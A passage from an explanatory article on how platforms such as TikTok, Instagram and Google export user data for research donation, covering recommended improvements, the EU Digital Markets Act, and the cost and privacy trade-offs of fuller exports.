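Hase and colleagues recommend that platforms offer one permanent link for requesting data, publish documentation of what the exported files contain, include all the data they hold, and let users authorise researchers to receive data directly.

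Some improvements would be easy for companies to make. In May 2024, Instagram users had four days to download a finished file and TikTok users had four or five, so a donor who went away for a week could miss it. Hase and colleagues suggest allowing at least 30 days. They also want platforms to announce changes to the files 30 days in advance. In one project, Google changed its file formats during data collection and didn't reply when the researchers asked for help.

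Even a simple field can mislead without documentation. YouTube's files have listed "seen videos" without explaining whether a video counts as seen as soon as it appears on the screen or only after some time. In one research project, Google's location data implied that people had walked 200 kilometres in half an hour. The researchers couldn't correct such errors because they didn't know how Google had produced the figures.

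The recommendation to provide complete data would help most with studying algorithms. Lena's second video from the first section could look like this:

| | TikTok's export | A fuller export |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 22:41:10 | 22:41:10 |
| Video | Link | Link, description and creator |
| Watch time | Not included | 42 seconds |
| Where she saw it | Not included | For You feed |
| Advertisement | Not included | No |

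With a fuller file, researchers would no longer have to guess watch times from the gaps between videos or treat advertisements as recommendations. Lena could also read the list before deciding whether to donate it, but the file would reveal more about her if it leaked.

Under the fourth recommendation, Lena could tell TikTok to send a research team only her watch history for the six weeks before an election. She would then avoid the steps where many participants drop out.

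### What the Digital Markets Act adds

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on large companies it calls gatekeepers, and the services it covers include TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Google Search. Since March 2024, these companies have had to give users free, continuous and real-time access to the data they provided or generated through their activity. They must give the same access to third parties that users authorise.

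Continuous access, like Meta's recurring exports, could help researchers build a longer record than a single Instagram export provides. The duty to provide this access doesn't depend on the user's reasons for wanting it, so the proposed change to the GDPR would not directly affect it.

It is less clear that these interfaces would reveal more about the algorithm. A watch history is data that a user generates, but a company could argue that it generated the scores and inferred interests itself. TikTok and Google also review the developers who want to use their interfaces, which gives them some control over who does research.

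A direct transfer would also reduce Lena's privacy. It would skip the filtering on her own device, so everything in the categories she had approved would go straight to the researchers' server. She might forget about the permission and go on sharing her viewing for months.

### Cost, security and other people's privacy

Platforms have some good reasons to limit what they release. A complete file would be attractive to anyone who got into a user's account. For noyb's complainant, it would have included his use of Grindr. Short download periods and identity checks reduce that risk, but Hase and colleagues note that the checks can put off the people who worry most about privacy. Letting users request only part of their data would reduce the risk without making the request harder.

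The GDPR also requires that a copy not adversely affect the rights of other people in the file, so a company may have to remove a friend's name or private messages. Meta gave this kind of reason for redacting records in the Molly Russell case. Protecting other people can justify removing parts of a file but not refusing the whole request, and it hardly applies to watch times or labels for advertisements.

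The strength of the argument about cost depends on which data researchers want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lena watches 300 TikTok videos a day, and that the entry for each one records a watch time, feed label and score in 100 bytes. A year of entries would take up about 11 megabytes, less than many short videos. If TikTok also kept the scores of 1,000 rejected candidates for each video she watched, her file would grow to about 11 gigabytes, and files for 100 million users would total more than a billion gigabytes.

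Platforms could instead store a sample, such as the candidates for one randomly chosen video a day. This would add less than 40 megabytes a year to Lena's file and let researchers compare what TikTok showed her with what it nearly showed her. But the GDPR doesn't oblige companies to keep data just so users can request it, so this would require either a new law or a willing company.
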